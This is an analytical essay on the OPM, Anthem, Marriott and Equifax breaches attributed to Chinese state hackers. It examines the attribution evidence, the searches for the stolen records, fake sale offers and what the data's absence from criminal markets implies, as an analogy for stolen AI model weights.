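# Databases stolen by Chinese state hackers that never surfaced, and what they suggest about stolen AI model weights

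## What was stolen in the four breaches, and how strong is the case against China?

Between 2014 and 2018 four American organisations discovered that hackers had stolen their records on a large part of the country's population. They were the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which vets federal employees and keeps files on them; the health insurer Anthem; the hotel group Marriott; and the credit bureau Equifax. US officials blame China for all four thefts. Stolen databases of this size often end up for sale on a criminal market or dumped on the open internet, but nobody has publicly confirmed a copy of any of these. Many analysts conclude that Chinese intelligence took the records for its own use and has kept them. That conclusion depends on the Chinese state being behind the thefts, and the public evidence for this is much stronger for some of the breaches than for others.

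A theft of AI model weights would raise the same question. For a thief's purposes, a model such as the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Those numbers are set by training, which is very expensive for the leading models. Anyone who then has the file and suitable computers can run the model without paying the developer or being bound by its restrictions. As with a database, copying the file leaves the original in place, and further copies cost almost nothing. A state that stole a leading model's weights might keep them secret, or copies might leak to companies and criminals. The four databases offer a rare chance to see what happens to a large, valuable file after a state, by most accounts, has stolen it.

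Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Investigators can often tell from the malicious software, rented servers and working habits that one group was behind several break-ins, but they need further evidence, such as a name or a military unit, to show that the group worked for a government. In China, the possible employers include the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which is the armed forces, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police, is relevant here mainly because its minister was in Washington when China gave its own account of the OPM theft. Some hackers are contractors, either private companies or freelancers, who work for state customers and may have other customers too.

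### The Office of Personnel Management

OPM lost the most intimate material of the four. Applicants for a US security clearance fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about their relatives, foreign contacts, finances, health and past conduct. iTnews' *OPM hack linked to attack on US insurer Anthem* reported that the forms included details of past drug use and love affairs. Some files also had notes from investigators' interviews. OPM counted 21.5 million people whose Social Security numbers and other sensitive details were stolen with these background files, according to CHIPS (2015), a US Navy magazine. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were applicants' spouses or partners. The total leaves out relatives and friends whose names and addresses appear on the forms without a Social Security number.

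OPM thought it highly likely that the stolen background investigation files included anyone it had investigated since 2000. According to Dark Reading, Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, said they also included people who had applied for a federal job in the mid-1980s and may never have been hired. OPM first estimated that the intruders had stolen the fingerprints of about 1.1 million people. In September 2015, *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) raised that figure to 5.6 million, after officials found archived records that they had not analysed before. A separate theft of personnel files affected 4.2 million current and former employees. Some 3.6 million of them were also among the 21.5 million people in the background investigation breach, according to Federal News Network's *21.5 million people impacted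 by breach of OPM's background investigation databases*, so the two thefts together affected about 22.1 million people.

The earliest known trace of an intruder in OPM's network dates from July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). In March 2014 a third party warned OPM of a breach. While OPM's staff watched, the intruder copied documents describing the systems that held the background files. On 7 May an intruder used a background-investigation contractor's login to open a second foothold. On 27 May OPM expelled the intruder it knew about but missed the other one, who took the background files in July and August. The personnel files were stolen in December through an Interior Department data centre, and the fingerprints around 26 March 2015. OPM discovered the breach that April, when one of its contractors noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a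 web domain registered under the name of Captain America's alter ego, Steve Rogers. CCDCOE's *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*, a summary by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, dates the final lockout to 30 June.

This list may be incomplete. OPM logged activity on its network so poorly that the committee's staff thought the country would never know with certainty everything the intruders took, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

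The same inquiry is much less detailed about who did it. CBS News remarked that it "did not go into great detail about who was responsible". The inquiry's staff thought that the group Axiom was "likely" behind the breach found in March 2014, and the group Deep Panda behind those found in April 2015. According to Federal News Network, they based this on the malware and on procedures similar to those in other hacks already publicly linked to the two groups. The House Oversight Committee's own summary, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), blames only a "foreign adversary" and describes the 2014 and 2015 breaches as probably connected and possibly coordinated.

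A better clue is the hackers' shared methods. Sources told Reuters in 2015 that the OPM intruders had used a rare remote-control tool called Sakula, which had also appeared in the Anthem breach. In both cases the hackers had also registered deceptively named websites to capture employees' passwords. Security researchers tied the Anthem group to the MSS. This makes a fair case that the same hackers were behind both breaches, though a shared tool can also mean a shared supplier, and the FBI later arrested a Chinese national whom it accused of conspiring with others to use the same malware. Experts also disagree about who employed the hackers. AP's *Equifax hack highlights China interest in U.S. personal data* describes Deep Panda as a group with links to the Chinese military, while people close to the OPM investigation told iTnews they were not yet sure which part of the Chinese government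 was responsible.

The rest of the case is statements by officials. The Obama administration chose not to blame China publicly, but current and former intelligence officials told reporters that Beijing's intelligence agency, or someone acting for it, was behind the OPM hack, according to CyberScoop. Donald Trump named China in January 2017, shortly before he took office. In September 2018 his national security adviser, John Bolton, spoke of the hacking of OPM "by China" and said the records, perhaps including his own, had "found a new residence in Beijing". He made the remark in passing during an answer about Americans' privacy and gave no evidence for it, according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the National Cyber Strategy* (2018). Bolton had access to classified intelligence, so his word has some weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

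On this evidence, the OPM hackers were very likely Chinese and likely worked for the Chinese state. Axios' *How a loan scammer clouded the OPM breach's China link* (2018) examined a loan-fraud case that raised some doubts for a time. It is still unclear which agency the hackers served.

### Anthem

Prosecutors have described the Anthem theft in detail. It began on 18 February 2014, when the hackers sent employees of an Anthem subsidiary a deceptive email with a link to malware, which ran on at least one computer there. From that computer, they went on to use at least 50 accounts and compromise at least 90 systems before they reached the enterprise data warehouse, where Anthem stored personal information in bulk. They studied the warehouse in October and November. In December 2014 and January 2015 they ran queries on it, packed the results into encrypted archives and moved these through a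 commercial file-transfer service, first to computers they controlled in the United States and then to computers in China. Anthem discovered the breach on 27 January and had shut the hackers out by the end of the month.

The archives held data on about 78.8 million people: names, dates of birth, Social Security and health identification numbers, addresses, telephone numbers, emails, employment details and incomes. Anthem estimated that at least 12 million of them were under eighteen. Anthem, a health insurer, told AP it had no evidence that the hackers took medical information, so "health records" is a misleading name for the stolen data.

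The day-by-day account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019), in which a grand jury in Indiana charged Fujie Wang, a resident of Shenzhen, and a second man whose real name it did not know. It has the sort of detail that makes an attribution credible. Wang confirmed his control of a web domain that he had registered with false information, and malware in another victim's network used an address on that domain. His colleague paid for a rented server in Arizona through the Chinese payment service Alipay. But the grand jury did not allege any link to the Chinese state. The press release that announced the case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions*, does not allege one either. The indictment describes the two as members of a sophisticated group "operating in China" and names no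 ministry, military unit or government customer. It charges them with conspiracy, wire fraud and damage to computers, but not economic espionage. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence of state direction, or they may have had it from intelligence that they did not want to show in court. Wang's group may also have chosen its own targets.

The closest thing to an official finding of government involvement is in the *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* (2016) between Anthem and US state insurance departments, which had examined the company after the breach with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. According to the agreement, CrowdStrike was highly confident that it knew who the attacker was, but had only medium confidence that a foreign government was behind the attack. The public documents don't name that government. Medium confidence here means that people interpret the information in various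 ways or hold alternative views, or that the information is credible but too unreliable to support more confidence. The examiners said they had reviewed the work of Anthem and its security consultants, Mandiant, but had not run their own investigation or verified the underlying data.

Private researchers went further, but disagreed about which arm of the Chinese state was involved. SecurityWeek cited claims that the attackers had ties to the PLA and had worked with a Chinese firm called Topsec, while researchers cited by Reuters pointed to the MSS. Researchers also disagreed about what the group was after. An analyst at the security firm FireEye saw the hackers take only personal information, but CrowdStrike said they also stole defence and industrial secrets. According to the indictment, the group also took confidential business information from another large American company, which partly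 supports CrowdStrike's account.

The evidence that hackers in China stole Anthem's data is strong, but "medium confidence" is still a fair rating for the claim that they did it for the state.

### Marriott

The intruders entered the reservation system of Starwood, the hotel company behind Sheraton and Westin, in 2014. They were still there when Marriott bought Starwood in 2016. Marriott confirmed the breach in November 2018 and at first warned that up to 500 million guests might be affected. In January 2019, it lowered the upper limit to 383 million guest records (Marriott, 2019). Many guests had several records, so fewer people were affected, but the company could not determine how many. The data included names, addresses, birth dates, contact details and dates of arrival and departure, along with 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers and another 20.3 million that Marriott described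 as encrypted. It also included about 8.6 million payment cards, of which about 354,000 had not expired by September 2018.

The company had said that strong encryption (AES-128) protected the card numbers and the remaining passport numbers, and that it had no evidence that the intruder had the key. In April 2024 it corrected itself, saying that the card numbers and some of the passport numbers had instead been protected with SHA-1, a hash function that scrambles data one way and uses no key. Because passport and card numbers are short, an attacker may be able to hash every possible number and look for matches, unless the company mixed in a secret value first. An attacker may therefore be able to read well over 5.25 million passport numbers.

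The public case against China is weakest for the Marriott breach. It began with press reports. *Clues in Marriott hack implicate China* (Bing, 2018) cited three unnamed sources who said that private investigators had found tools and methods familiar from earlier attacks attributed to Chinese hackers. The sources also cautioned that other parties had the same tools, some of which had been posted online. One source said investigators suspected that several groups had been inside Starwood's network at once. If so, proof that Chinese hackers were in the network would not show that they took the database.

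Michael Sussmann, a former Justice Department official, told Bing that the length of the intrusion was itself a clue, because spies are more patient than card thieves. The clue is modest, since prosecutors say the Equifax thieves, whom they identify as soldiers, needed only about three months.

A few days after Bing's report, the New York Times linked the Marriott hack to a Chinese intelligence operation that had also targeted health insurers and security-clearance files. The secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, confirmed this the next day, according to The Washington Times (2018). When a television interviewer mentioned Marriott as the latest case of Chinese espionage, Pompeo answered "That's right", in a clip played at the start of Myre's report for NPR. No public indictment followed. China is the leading suspect, because Pompeo is very unlikely to have contradicted his own intelligence agencies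 and the hacking tools also point to China. But nobody has published evidence that would let outsiders rule out other suspects.

### Equifax

Equifax disclosed its breach in the summer of 2017. The hackers had got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, widely used web software that ran the page where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. They spent several weeks learning how the company's databases were structured and ran about 9,000 queries in all. Then they compressed the results, split them into smaller files and downloaded them to computers outside the United States. They took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of nearly 150 million Americans (prosecutors also give the figure as about 145 million) and at least 10 million driver's licence numbers. Prosecutors say they also stole trade secrets, namely Equifax's database designs and data compilations.

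In February 2020 a grand jury in Atlanta charged Wu Zhiyong, Wang Qian, Xu Ke and Liu Lei with the Equifax theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, all four belonged to the PLA's 54th Research Institute. This is the most specific accusation in any of the four cases, because it names both the people and their employer, and prosecutors would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt if the men ever come to trial. It is still only an allegation, and the men are presumed innocent. The thieves hid their activity by sending traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiping log files every day, and the department did not explain in its announcement how investigators traced the activity from those servers to the four men. Even so, Equifax is the best-supported of the four attributions.

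Prosecutors could have had excellent evidence on OPM and still brought no similar charges. When Attorney General William Barr announced the Equifax case, he said the United States does not normally prosecute members of foreign militaries or intelligence services for what they do abroad, because it regards traditional spying as separate from domestic crime. He justified the exception by the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data. The OPM files were a government's own personnel records, which are a very traditional target for spies.

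### Barr's list and China's answers

*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members* describes China's "voracious appetite for the personal data of Americans" and lists the OPM, Marriott and Anthem thefts alongside Equifax. Barr added that such data could help China build AI tools and pick intelligence targets. His speech remains the clearest statement by a senior US official that one government was behind all four thefts. On Anthem, it goes beyond what his own department had charged nine months earlier. However, he presented evidence only for Equifax, and the public evidence on the other three is uneven.

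| Breach | Records | Dates | Accused party | Type of public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | 21.5 million people's background files; 5.6 million people's fingerprints; 4.2 million personnel files | Access from 2012; removal July 2014 to March 2015 | Chinese state, agency disputed | House inquiry, shared malware, officials' statements |
| Anthem | 78.8 million people | Access from February 2014; removal December 2014 to January 2015 | Group operating in China; state role suspected | Indictment of two men; regulators' medium-confidence finding |
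| Marriott | Up to 383 million guest records; 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers | Access from 2014; confirmed November 2018 | Chinese intelligence | Officials' statements; press reports from unnamed sources |
| Equifax | Nearly 150 million people | About three months in 2017 | Four members of the PLA | Indictment |

China has consistently denied involvement, in varying terms. On the Marriott breach, the foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang told Reuters that China opposed every form of cyber attack and would investigate if anyone offered evidence. The day after the Equifax charges, Geng said that China's government, military and their personnel "never engage in cyber theft of trade secrets", a phrase reported in both CGTN's *China says it never engages in cyber theft after U.S. charge* (2020) and Xinhua's *China refutes US accusation of cyber theft* (2020). That denial covers the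 alleged theft of Equifax's database designs but not of the Social Security numbers, so it could be true even if China had taken personal data for intelligence purposes. The narrow wording may be habit, since Geng also said that China opposes any kind of cyber attack.

In June 2015 China dismissed the accusation that it had hacked OPM as "irresponsible and unscientific". Its response that December was more unusual than a denial, because it attributed the breach to criminals. After the minister of public security, Guo Shengkun, met the US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security in Washington on 1 December for talks on cybercrime, Xinhua reported that an investigation had found the breach to be "a criminal case rather than a state-sponsored cyber attack". *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible* (Poplin, 2015) cites this statement alongside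 a Washington Post report that China had arrested a handful of hackers over the theft. The arrests came shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, when the two countries signed an agreement on cyber espionage.

There are good reasons to doubt this version. Nextgov's *China has arrested alleged OPM hackers* (2015) noted that nobody outside China had verified the arrests, and one US official told the Post that people in China have been arrested before for things they did not do. Xinhua gave no motive for the crime and did not mention whether the Americans agreed with its finding, according to Fortune (2015). The claim also seems to have been missing from the agency's Chinese-language coverage of the talks, CyberScoop reported, which would suggest that Beijing wrote it for foreign readers. The arrests also came at a convenient time, just before a summit where hacking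 was a contentious issue. Still, if the police did arrest the culprits, the hackers were within reach of the Chinese police, and Beijing and Washington disagree only about whom they worked for.

Some US officials told the Post that the hackers may have been MSS contractors who acted on their own initiative, knowing that the ministry would want the data. Both governments would then be partly right, since nobody had ordered the theft but Chinese intelligence had the files. But a private firm or a few freelancers would have had the clearance files before any ministry did, and could have kept a copy to sell.

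## How does anyone know that the records never surfaced?

If a contractor kept a copy of the OPM files and sold it, outsiders would learn of the sale only if somebody noticed the data and worked out where it came from. Intelligence agencies, police, security firms and journalists all looked for stolen records after these breaches, but they looked much harder for some than for others. The published searches seem to stop in February 2020.

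### How investigators look for stolen records

Much of the work consists of security companies monitoring the forums and marketplaces where thieves advertise stolen data. Many of these sites are on the dark web, which people can reach only with special software such as Tor, which hides users' identities and locations. New listings often appear soon after a theft. Richard Bejtlich, FireEye's chief security strategist, said in 2015 that payment cards stolen from a major retailer go on sale within a day and that the sellers advertise them as fresh, according to Business Insurance.

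Anyone can write a listing, so a listing alone proves little, but sellers often offer a sample that investigators can test. In June 2015, a text file of more than 23,000 user records, all with US government email addresses, circulated on a dark-web forum called Hell. Some people offered to sell it as part of a larger set of records stolen from OPM. The journalist Brian Krebs (Krebs on Security, 2015) doubted the claim and described two ways to check such a file. One is to pick email addresses from it at random and try to open new accounts with them on the website that supposedly lost the data. Most sites allow only one account per address, so if the site rejects them all as already registered, the file very probably came from there.

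Investigators can also look at the first few entries. User databases usually list people in the order they joined, and the earliest accounts tend to belong to the staff who built the site. In this file, those accounts had email addresses ending in unicor.gov, the domain of Federal Prison Industries, a government company that uses prison labour. The company told Krebs that the file seemed to come from an intrusion it had discovered in September 2013 and never made public.

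Those tests suit a list of website accounts. To check a sample of OPM's background files, investigators would have to compare it with the originals or ask the people named in it about details they had given to nobody else. Unusual details make the source easier to identify. Notes from a security-clearance interview would almost certainly have come from the clearance system, and a Starwood guest's arrival and departure dates would point to Marriott. But a list of names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from Equifax would look much like a list of the same details stolen from any other company.

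Governments can search in ways that private firms cannot. *US wonders* (Bridis, 2015), an AP story, reported that American agencies were using secret "beacons" across the internet to monitor traffic on foreign networks for files with the same properties as the stolen personnel records. Its two sources were directly involved in the investigation and spoke anonymously because some of the techniques were classified. The story gives no technical details, but its description suggests sensors that recognise a file by features such as its name, size or format. If so, a thief could probably defeat them by encrypting or repackaging the files, as the Anthem hackers did before moving the stolen data to China. The sensors also could not detect copies on offline computers, and the Obama administration believed that such copies of the OPM data existed.

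The same agencies searched the communications of foreign hackers for credible mentions of the theft. This method could reveal a private sale that market monitors would miss, but only if the agencies were already reading the buyer's or seller's messages.

Investigators can also work backwards from a fraud by looking for something the victims share, such as an employer, a bank or an insurer, which may be where the criminals got their details. The shared source is easy to spot after a small breach. But the Equifax hackers took details of nearly 150 million people in a country with about 250 million adults, so roughly six in ten victims of any unrelated fraud would be in the Equifax file by chance. To trace a fraud to Equifax, investigators would need better evidence, such as a mistake that appears only in Equifax's files.

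### What the searches found

The OPM search was by far the most powerful. The FBI led it through a task force of 19 intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, including the National Security Agency, the CIA and the Secret Service. The two people who spoke to AP said investigators had watched the underground markets and found no trace of the data.

AP also published its story very early, on 18 June 2015, two months after OPM discovered the breach, when investigators did not yet know how much was missing. AP's sources thought the thefts affected up to 14 million people, but the eventual total was about 22 million. The sources worried that their disclosure might encourage Beijing to sell some of the data secretly to make the theft look like the work of ordinary criminals. Even a sale would therefore have left some doubt about who stole the data.

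That November, Bejtlich said there was no credible reporting that the OPM data was for sale, which he took as a sign that a foreign government was responsible. His remark is weaker evidence than the agencies' search, because he was describing what others had reported and did not claim that FireEye had searched for the data itself. Jeff Coburn of the FBI's cyber division declined to comment directly. More than a year after the breach, *OPM Breach*, a security newsletter for Boeing's staff, relayed news that nobody had yet found the data for sale on the darknet.

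For Anthem, the public evidence is mostly the company's own word. In December 2016, Anthem and state regulators agreed on a letter telling the parents of affected children that there was no evidence of identity theft from the attack. *Chinese Nationals Indicted in Massive Anthem Hack* (Commins, 2019) reports that when prosecutors announced the indictment of Fujie Wang in May 2019, the company again said it had no evidence that the stolen information had led to fraud. Anthem had good reason to want this to be true, since at one point it faced 129 lawsuits over the breach in a single federal court.

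Some of the customers who sued Anthem disagreed that the records never surfaced. *In re Anthem, Inc. Data Breach Litigation* (2018), the order in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a settlement, states that some named plaintiffs had experienced fraudulent use of their personal information and others had not. The case settled before the court had tested the plaintiffs' legal theories beyond the opening stage. Every year, criminals defraud many people in any group of 79 million by other means, so these complaints are weak evidence that anyone misused the data stolen from Anthem.

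CrowdStrike told the state regulators that, in its experience, the suspected government's attacks had not led to personal information reaching anyone outside that government. CrowdStrike was describing other thefts and did not present this as the result of a search for Anthem's records. The summary at the front of the *Regulatory Settlement Agreement* omits that qualification and states the firm's experience as fact. The examiners also stopped receiving information from Anthem in mid-July 2015, less than six months after the company discovered the breach. HIPAA Journal reported the opposite, that Anthem's data appeared to have reached non-state groups, but this was probably a misreading, since the examiners' public report contains no such finding.

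The broadest private search was for the Equifax data. In February 2019, 17 months after the company disclosed the breach, CNBC asked eight experts where the data was, and none of them knew. According to Gizmodo Australia, they included senior security managers and "hunters" who search the dark web for stolen information. PYMNTS reported that the data had not appeared on any of the hundreds of underground sites that sell stolen information, and that the experts had not seen anyone use it for fraud. Equifax's security chief, Jamil Farshchi, said the company had worked with federal and state authorities and found no sign that anyone had disclosed the data, used it or offered it for sale.

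The experts accepted that a thief might wait while the data was too "hot" to sell. But they thought anyone who wanted money would have sold it by then, because old data is worth less to criminals, according to The Block's *Equifax's stolen data has not been used for quick monetary gains*. That argument is stronger for addresses and driving licences, which go out of date, than for birth dates, which never change, or Social Security numbers, which rarely do. A criminal could still sell birth dates and Social Security numbers years later.

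When prosecutors charged the four Chinese soldiers a year after CNBC's report, Krebs on Security (2020) found "exactly zero evidence" that anything close to the size of the stolen Equifax database had gone on sale. The FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, said there was no evidence "at this time" that anyone was using the data, according to The Verge Today, an unofficial copy of a Verge report.

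The evidence is weakest for Marriott's records, for which there seems to be only one published check. AP reported in February 2020 that experts who monitor the dark web had seen no sign of anyone selling Marriott or Equifax data to common criminals for identity theft or card fraud. AP did not name the experts or say where they had looked.

| Breach | Latest published check | How long after the breach became public | Who looked |
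|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | November 2015 (repeated in a later Boeing newsletter) | 5 months | FBI-led task force; a FireEye strategist relying on public reporting |
| Anthem | May 2019 | 4 years 3 months | The company itself |
| Equifax | February 2020 | 2 years 5 months | Eight experts interviewed by CNBC; Krebs on Security; unnamed dark-web monitors |
| Marriott | February 2020 | 1 year 3 months | Unnamed dark-web monitors |

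There appears to be no published check on any of the four after February 2020. Intelligence agencies and security companies may well have kept looking without announcing it, and a monitor who finds nothing has little to publish. But when the OPM breach returned to the news in 2026, the issue was protection for the victims rather than a new search. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) warned that foreign intelligence services could hold the records for years and combine them with information from other intrusions.

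Free credit and identity monitoring for victims of the OPM breach lasted ten years from the date each person enrolled, and the government was due to end it entirely by 30 September 2026, according to My Federal Retirement's *Free OPM Data Breach ID Theft Protection Is Expiring* (2026). Nextgov's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) described the emails telling users that their cover was ending. Such services usually cannot identify the source of a fraud, but they alert people to accounts opened in their names. Without them, victims are less likely to notice if someone starts using the OPM data years after the theft.

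### Offers that turned out to be false

People sometimes pretend to have data from a famous breach. The prison company's user list was one of several supposed sightings of OPM records in the summer of 2015. Motherboard, a technology news site, examined the claims and found no evidence for any of them.

The news site Vocativ noticed dark-web sellers who described their listings as "updated 4.22" and suggested that the number might refer to the 4.2 million people in OPM's personnel files. Motherboard thought it was much more likely to be a date, 22 April. The listings were for credit card data, which OPM probably did not keep on its employees.

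Another claim came from the founder of One World Labs, a security company, who told Fox News that he had found OPM data on the dark web and that people were actively trading it (*Records from government data breach surface on darknet, says expert*). But the company's chief executive told Motherboard that the founder had not verified the data and had no way to do so. The chief executive's impression was that someone had archived the material and was not offering it for sale.

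The Equifax fakes appeared even faster. Within hours of the company's announcement of the breach in September 2017, people calling themselves PastHole put up a site on the Tor network demanding 600 bitcoin, then worth about $2.5 million. They threatened to publish all the data, except the credit card numbers, on 15 September. They had no known history, provided no sample and did not answer messages, according to International Business Times. The owner of the hosting service told Vice that he had decided the site was a scam and deleted it. SecurityWeek reported that another hacker used Twitter to offer access to Equifax's servers, then locked his account after researchers called him a scammer.

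Roberts (2017), in *Equifax*, mentioned other hackers who claimed to be selling some of the data, but Roberts could not tell whether it was authentic. If any of those offers had been real and substantial, CNBC's experts would probably have known by 2019. A later seller on BreachForums, a large criminal forum, also claimed to have Equifax data. Red Hot Cyber described that claim as unconfirmed and treated it as separate from the 2017 theft.

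None of these episodes is a real exception. They show that a listing is poor evidence of a leak, because sellers would have claimed to have the OPM and Equifax data whether or not anyone had leaked it.

### The Langley loans

The strongest sign that OPM data might have leaked was a loan fraud in Virginia. In 2015 and 2016, Langley Federal Credit Union in Newport News received many online applications for membership and loans that impostors made in other people's names. It paid out the loans before it discovered the fraud. It paid car loans by cheque to people posing as vehicle sellers, and personal loans into newly opened accounts, from which the fraudsters transferred or withdrew the money.

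On 18 June 2018 federal prosecutors announced that a Maryland woman had pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme that, they said, used the stolen details of victims of the OPM breach. A co-defendant had pleaded guilty a week earlier. If those details came from OPM, ordinary criminals had obtained at least some of the data within about a year or two of the theft.

The prosecutors' wording could mean that the fraudsters used information stolen from OPM, or only that the people they impersonated had also been in OPM's files. The evidence supported only the second reading. Three days after the announcement, the U.S. Attorney's Office revised the headline and added a statement, now at the top of *Woman Pleads Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy and ID Theft* (2018), that many victims of the loan fraud had identified themselves as victims of the OPM breach and that the government was still investigating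 where the fraudsters had obtained the details. The fraudsters' guilty pleas do not cover the source of the details, according to Credit Union Times.

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Gerry Connolly, both of Virginia, demanded an explanation. Assistant Attorney General Stephen Boyd replied to Warner on 9 July. He apologised for the confusion and said the original announcement had implied "a premature conclusion" about the source. Investigators had not established whether the details came from OPM. The victims also had employment and location in common, Boyd wrote, so the details could have come from another source they shared. CyberScoop's *DOJ regrets the error on OPM-linked fraud case* (2018) published the letter.

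Boyd's alternative is plausible. People who work for the same employer in the same area may share a payroll company, a clinic or a bank, and any of these could have lost their details. Newport News is also in a part of Virginia with many military and government workers, so a large share of any group of fraud victims there would have been in OPM's files anyway. But Boyd only withdrew the claim of a link with OPM and did not rule one out.

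Connolly had a different reason for doubt. He told CyberScoop that if the fraudsters had used data from the breach, it would be "hard to believe" that there were not more victims (*Lawmakers demand answers in wake of strange OPM identity fraud lawsuit*, 2018). This is a good argument against a wide leak, since criminals with millions of federal workers' files would be very unlikely to stop at one credit union. It is much weaker against a small leak, because if someone had sold a few hundred records to a single gang, the result might have looked very much like the Langley fraud.

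People's own accounts of identity theft can also be wrong or dishonest. An analyst at US Customs and Border Protection had run up debts on travel, furniture and other purchases. To clean up her credit history before a background check, she swore that an identity thief had used her details and blamed the OPM breach. Her lenders wrote off about $34,664. When investigators interviewed her in March 2018, she first claimed that she had paid the debts in full, then went back to blaming the breach. She pleaded guilty in August 2019, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former CBP Employee Pleads Guilty to Using OPM Data Breach* (2019). Without that investigation, her lenders' files would still show an apparent case of fraud using OPM data.

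### What the searches could have missed

Monitoring markets can detect stolen data only if sellers advertise it. A thief with one rich customer has no need to advertise, and a public listing would warn the victims and make the data less valuable to that customer. In 2019, Gizmodo Australia raised the possibility that the Equifax hackers were storing the data somewhere discreet, or had sold it quietly to a buyer with no interest in fraud, such as an intelligence service. Either would explain why CNBC's experts did not find the data.

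Social Security numbers create a different problem, because so many copies are already in circulation. Years before the Equifax breach, Krebs on Security described an identity-theft service that sold Social Security numbers, birth records and credit reports on millions of Americans. Its operators had broken into computers at large data brokers, including LexisNexis and the employment-screening firm HireRight. Hackers have stolen Social Security numbers from many other companies too. Much of the stolen data online took little skill to obtain. Troy Hunt, who runs the leak-checking site Have I Been Pwned, told ProPublica's *Identity Theft Surged During the Pandemic* that most of the 11.7 billion email addresses and usernames in his collection came from young people who had found unsecured data after watching a few instructional videos.

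With so much stolen data on the market, a small extract from one of the four databases could easily go unrecognised. A seller could take 10,000 names and Social Security numbers from the Equifax file, mix them with records from other breaches and sell them without naming a source. A buyer would care whether the numbers worked and would have little reason to ask where they came from. Krebs's 2020 finding covered hauls roughly the size of the Equifax theft, so it does not rule out a sale like this. OPM's interview notes and Marriott's travel dates would be easier to recognise, but a seller could leave those out and keep only the ordinary details.

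### What "never surfaced" can mean

How sure anyone can be that the records never surfaced depends on how much data might have leaked and how publicly. It is very unlikely that anyone has published one of the four databases in full. Journalists, security firms and collectors such as Hunt watch for large leaks, and millions of people could recognise their own answers in an OPM file. A leak that large would probably have made the news even if nobody had searched for it specifically, so in this case it matters little that no checks have been published since 2020.

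It is also unlikely that anyone openly sold a large part of the Equifax data, at least up to early 2020. The evidence is weaker for Marriott and Anthem, because fewer people outside the companies are known to have looked. The agencies searched thoroughly for the OPM records, but very early. The reason for confidence about later years is that such distinctive records would be hard to sell widely without somebody noticing.

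Public evidence reveals almost nothing about private sales, or about a few thousand records in a criminal's larger list. "Never surfaced" therefore means that nobody has publicly confirmed a recognisable part of any of the four databases on a criminal market, a leak site or the open internet. It does not mean that only one organisation has a copy, or that no criminal has ever used one.

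## Does the silence show that an intelligence service has the data?

Many investigators have treated the lack of sightings as evidence about the thief. Their argument is that criminals steal personal data for money, so they sell it quickly, before victims and banks take precautions. Nobody saw these records on sale, so they conclude that the thief was probably a government. US officials were already reasoning this way in June 2015. Bridis reported that they were increasingly confident China was responsible, and cited the lack of any credible offer to sell the data as one sign.

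Silence is reasonable evidence that an intelligence service has the data, but its strength depends on how often data stolen by criminals also fails to surface. Silence also doesn't show which government has the data, since Russian spies would have as little reason as Chinese ones to advertise Americans' clearance files. The investigators who in 2019 suspected a state buyer in the Equifax case had in mind a country "like Russia or China", according to Gizmodo Australia. The case against China in particular has to come from other evidence, such as malware, servers and intelligence.

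### How much is the silence worth?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the dependence clear. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3 that a state committed a theft rather than a criminal, which is a probability of 25%. Suppose also that 90% of state thefts stay silent, meaning that nobody publicly confirms a sighting of the data, but only 10% of criminal thefts do. The theorem multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two percentages:

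(1/3) × (90%/10%) = 3, or odds of 3 to 1 for a state.

Suppose states commit 100 of 400 thefts and criminals commit the other 300. If the data from 90 of the state thefts and 30 of the criminal ones never surfaces, then states committed 90 of those 120 thefts, or 75%.

If 30% of criminal thefts stay silent instead of 10%, there are 90 silent thefts by criminals and 90 by states, so the probability that a state committed any given silent theft is only 50%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the share of criminal thefts that stay silent, which nobody knows well.

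The closest thing to a measurement is GAO's *Personal Information* (2007), a study by the audit office of the US Congress. It examined the 24 largest breaches that the news media had reported between January 2000 and June 2005. It found evidence of fraud on existing accounts after three breaches and of fraudulent new accounts after one. It found no clear evidence of identity theft after 18, and there was too little information to judge the other two. If 75% of criminal thefts led to no visible fraud, as 18 in 24 would suggest, silence would barely help an investigator tell whether an intelligence service has the data.

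| Share of criminal thefts that stay silent | Silent state thefts (of 100) | Silent criminal thefts (of 300) | Probability that a state did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 30% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 75% | 90 | 225 | 29% |

The 75% figure is almost certainly too high for thefts like these. GAO's sample included thefts other than hacking, and someone who steals a laptop may have no interest in the files on it. The Equifax hackers, by contrast, ran thousands of queries to find what they wanted. GAO also looked for fraud, not for offers to sell data. But its study gives good reason to doubt that the true figure is as low as 10%. Victims of identity theft often do not know how the thief got their details, and criminals may wait a year or more before using what they have stolen.

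Because of that delay, the silence was still weak evidence when the agencies searched for OPM's records, less than a year after the theft. It became stronger over time, at least for as long as people kept looking.

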